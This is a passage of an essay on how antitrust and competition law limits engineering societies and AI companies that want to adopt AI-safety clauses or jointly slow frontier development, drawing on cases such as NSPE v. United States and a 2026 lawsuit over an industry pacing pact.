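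### The ban on bidding

Section 11(c) of NSPE's code used to forbid members from competing on price. An engineer could not discuss fees with a potential client until the client had provisionally chosen an engineer. The ban applied regardless of the project's complexity or the client's experience.

The federal government sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. NSPE replied that engineers who had to underbid one another would cut corners, which could kill people. This is a respectable argument, because a client who can't judge the quality of a design may simply take the cheapest. But NSPE had weakened it in 1966 by letting members bid for foreign work where local law or practice required it, even though an underpriced bridge would be no safer abroad.

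The trial court held that the ban was illegal on its face, and made no findings about whether bidding would endanger anyone. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that no such findings were necessary. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. NSPE argued that competition itself was the danger. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and rejected the argument that engineers should get an exception because their projects affect public safety.

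The Court rejected the ban without deciding that NSPE was wrong about safety. Under its reasoning, even strong evidence that bidding led to collapses would not have saved the ban, because Congress had already chosen competition and a private society could not overrule it. By the same reasoning, better evidence of AI risk might not be enough to justify a restrictive clause.

However, the ruling did not force anyone to bid, and Quinn (1980) pointed out in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that it only stopped NSPE from forbidding bids by members who wanted to make them. The Court also accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and left NSPE free to seek permission for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

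The injunction barred NSPE from adopting any official opinion, policy statement or guideline that stated or implied that competitive bidding was unethical, and the Court held that this did not violate the First Amendment. A society therefore can't assume a restriction is legally safe just because it appears among a code's ideals instead of its enforceable rules.

### Other provisions that had to go

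NSPE deleted section 11(c) after the ruling. In the 1970s, ASCE also removed its canons against underbidding and supplanting other engineers, to comply with what Hoke describes as a Justice Department decree. In the 1990s, it dropped its ban on self-praising advertisements after the federal government advised that broad restrictions on advertising also limited price competition.

NSPE had a similar dispute over advertising. Its code had discouraged showmanship, slogans and jingles. In 1993 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, approved a settlement that prohibited NSPE from restricting truthful, non-deceptive advertising. NSPE deleted the wording, and its Board of Ethical Review revoked two opinions that had treated aggressive advertising as a breach of the code. In later opinions, the Board considered whether advertisements were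 truthful and complied with state registration law, and no longer whether they were undignified.

NSPE's duty to put the public first remained in force throughout. The government challenged rules that limited what engineers could charge or say to win work, and a duty to warn a client about a weak beam doesn't limit either.

### Three possible clauses on AI

Suppose a society required members to disclose evidence of catastrophic risk to their employer and, where necessary, to a regulator. Companies could still build and release whatever they liked, and customers might learn more about what they were buying, so this looks like ordinary professional regulation. Requiring engineers to send their findings to rival companies would be riskier, because competitors can use one another's release dates and test results to coordinate. Reporting to a manager or a public authority avoids most of that risk.

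A clause requiring members to meet a safety standard is also fairly ordinary. An example is the narrow duty of refusal proposed earlier, which bars members from approving a release while warning signs remain unassessed. It could delay a model by several weeks, but the refusal ends once a competent person has assessed the signs, and the developer can then compete freely. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to such a clause.

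Standards can still be abused. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable after volunteers on its boiler-code committee helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. One of the volunteers worked for the leading manufacturer of such devices. Similarly, a committee of employees from the largest AI developers might write a required test that only those developers could afford to run. An engineering society could reduce this danger by opening the committee to smaller companies and publishing the reasons for its decisions.

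The third clause would forbid members to help build any system above a certain capability. It could well be attacked as a collective refusal to deal, an agreement among competitors not to do business with somebody. Like the bidding ban, it would apply however careful the developer was. It would also restrict output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal "per se", meaning they do not examine the justification.

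The architects' ban on designing execution chambers is also a collective refusal, but it affects a tiny part of the construction market. A cap on AI capability would remove from the market the product that frontier developers most want to sell.

How a court would treat a refusal by engineers is unsettled. NSPE's ban applied to engineers who competed for clients, but most people who build frontier models are employees. Labour law gives unions some protection from antitrust suits when they bargain over working conditions, but a professional society is not a union, and a refusal on safety grounds may not count as a dispute about working conditions.

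The purpose of the refusal might also matter. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a boycott in which lawyers for poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until their fees went up. Engineers who refused to build a dangerous model would not be asking for more money, so they would have a better defence. But the 1978 ruling suggests that a good motive is not enough by itself.

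Competition law also creates a problem for Luegenbiehl and Davis's idea of a code as a convention among professionals. An antitrust lawyer could describe that convention as competing engineers agreeing to withhold their labour. This matters little when the rule is to follow a sensible standard, since clients benefit from that too. It matters more for a cap on capability, because the cap's purpose is to have engineers withhold work. If the society defended the cap by saying that competition was making developers reckless, it would be repeating NSPE's losing defence.

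### When the companies want to slow down together

AI companies face this problem more directly. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company mostly changes which company is ahead, but a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies set this up:

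- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is more defensible than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- If the companies formally commit to one another to pause, a court could treat the agreement as illegal per se.

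The commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an agreement. A professional code has the same problem, because a refusal clause that nobody enforced would attract few lawsuits but do little good.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. That distinction seems fair, because a client chooses to hire a cheap engineer, while a person killed by an escaped model would have had no say. But strangers also drive across cheap bridges, and the risk to them did not persuade the Court in 1978.

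This stopped being hypothetical on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly voiced agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin.

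Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, seeking an injunction and triple damages. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and press reports, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

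In the complaint, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after the 1978 case they don't need to. They may have more trouble proving an agreement, since several executives can support the same goal without committing to anything, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. An agreement would be easier to prove against a professional society, which publishes its rules and asks members to accept them.

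Triple damages could be large even if each customer lost very little. To use invented numbers, suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made three months of service worth 10% less. Each customer would have lost $6, for a total of $60 million, and triple damages would be $180 million. A society like IEEE, which closed an ethics hotline because somebody might sue, would surely take a risk of that size seriously.

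### Permission, suspicion and "regulatory capture"

The Trump administration's answers have given the companies little legal certainty. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, told Amodei in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

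Sacks's advice is sound for a company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but poor for companies acting together. An official's encouragement doesn't exempt them from the Sherman Act, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the White House's position. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September probably doesn't change that.

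Other commentators dispute how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Both views fit the cases reasonably well if the joint work is sharing test methods or agreeing on standards, but less well if the companies agree to hold back products.

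On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

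Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that big developers can absorb, and that they don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses use. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 40% for one earning $50 million.

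A law can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California's does from its heaviest duties. The drawback is that small models that anyone can download and modify may have few safeguards. Amodei's position on liability is also hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would probably ask for that protection. Still, Anthropic could believe everything it says about the danger and also profit from the rules.

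Engineering societies are open to the same suspicion. NSPE's proposal for licensed or certified overseers of AI development would create work for its own members.

### How a law could remove the obstacle

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A professional society could then tell its members to comply with the law and would not need to invent its own cap. It could also campaign for the law beforehand. Even the plaintiffs suing the AI companies say they do not object to asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

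The law would be hard to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that any AI bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. The Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could take the more modest step of issuing guidance on when a safety pause would be judged under the rule of reason. That guidance would reassure company lawyers, but it would not bind a court.

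Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to a state acting as a regulator. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state licensing board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The board in that case, made up mostly of practising dentists, had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth.

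The state legislature would first have to clearly authorise a limit on what AI systems engineers may build. If practising engineers controlled the board that wrote the detailed rule, a state official outside the profession would have to review the rule's substance and be able to veto or change it. The board would then face much less risk of an antitrust suit when it disciplined a licensed engineer for breaking the rule. But the rule would apply to few AI developers unless the state also narrowed its licensing exemptions, and a national society that applied one state's limit to members everywhere would probably lose the antitrust protection outside that state.

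### Outside the United States

European Union law may let professions forbid more. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. An engineering body could make a similar argument for a safety standard. A cap on AI capability would be harder to defend this way, because the court made clear in 2023 that this reasoning doesn't cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

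British competition law grew out of the EU's and has been free to diverge since Brexit. In 2023 the UK's competition authority published guidance on how rivals may cooperate on environmental goals, which could be a model for guidance on AI safety.

In Canada, competitors who agree to limit the supply of a product can commit a crime. But the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1982 that competition law did not prevent British Columbia's law society from restricting lawyers' advertising, because a provincial statute gave the society the power to regulate lawyers. Canadian engineering regulators also get their powers from provincial statutes, so they may be able to forbid more than a voluntary American society can.
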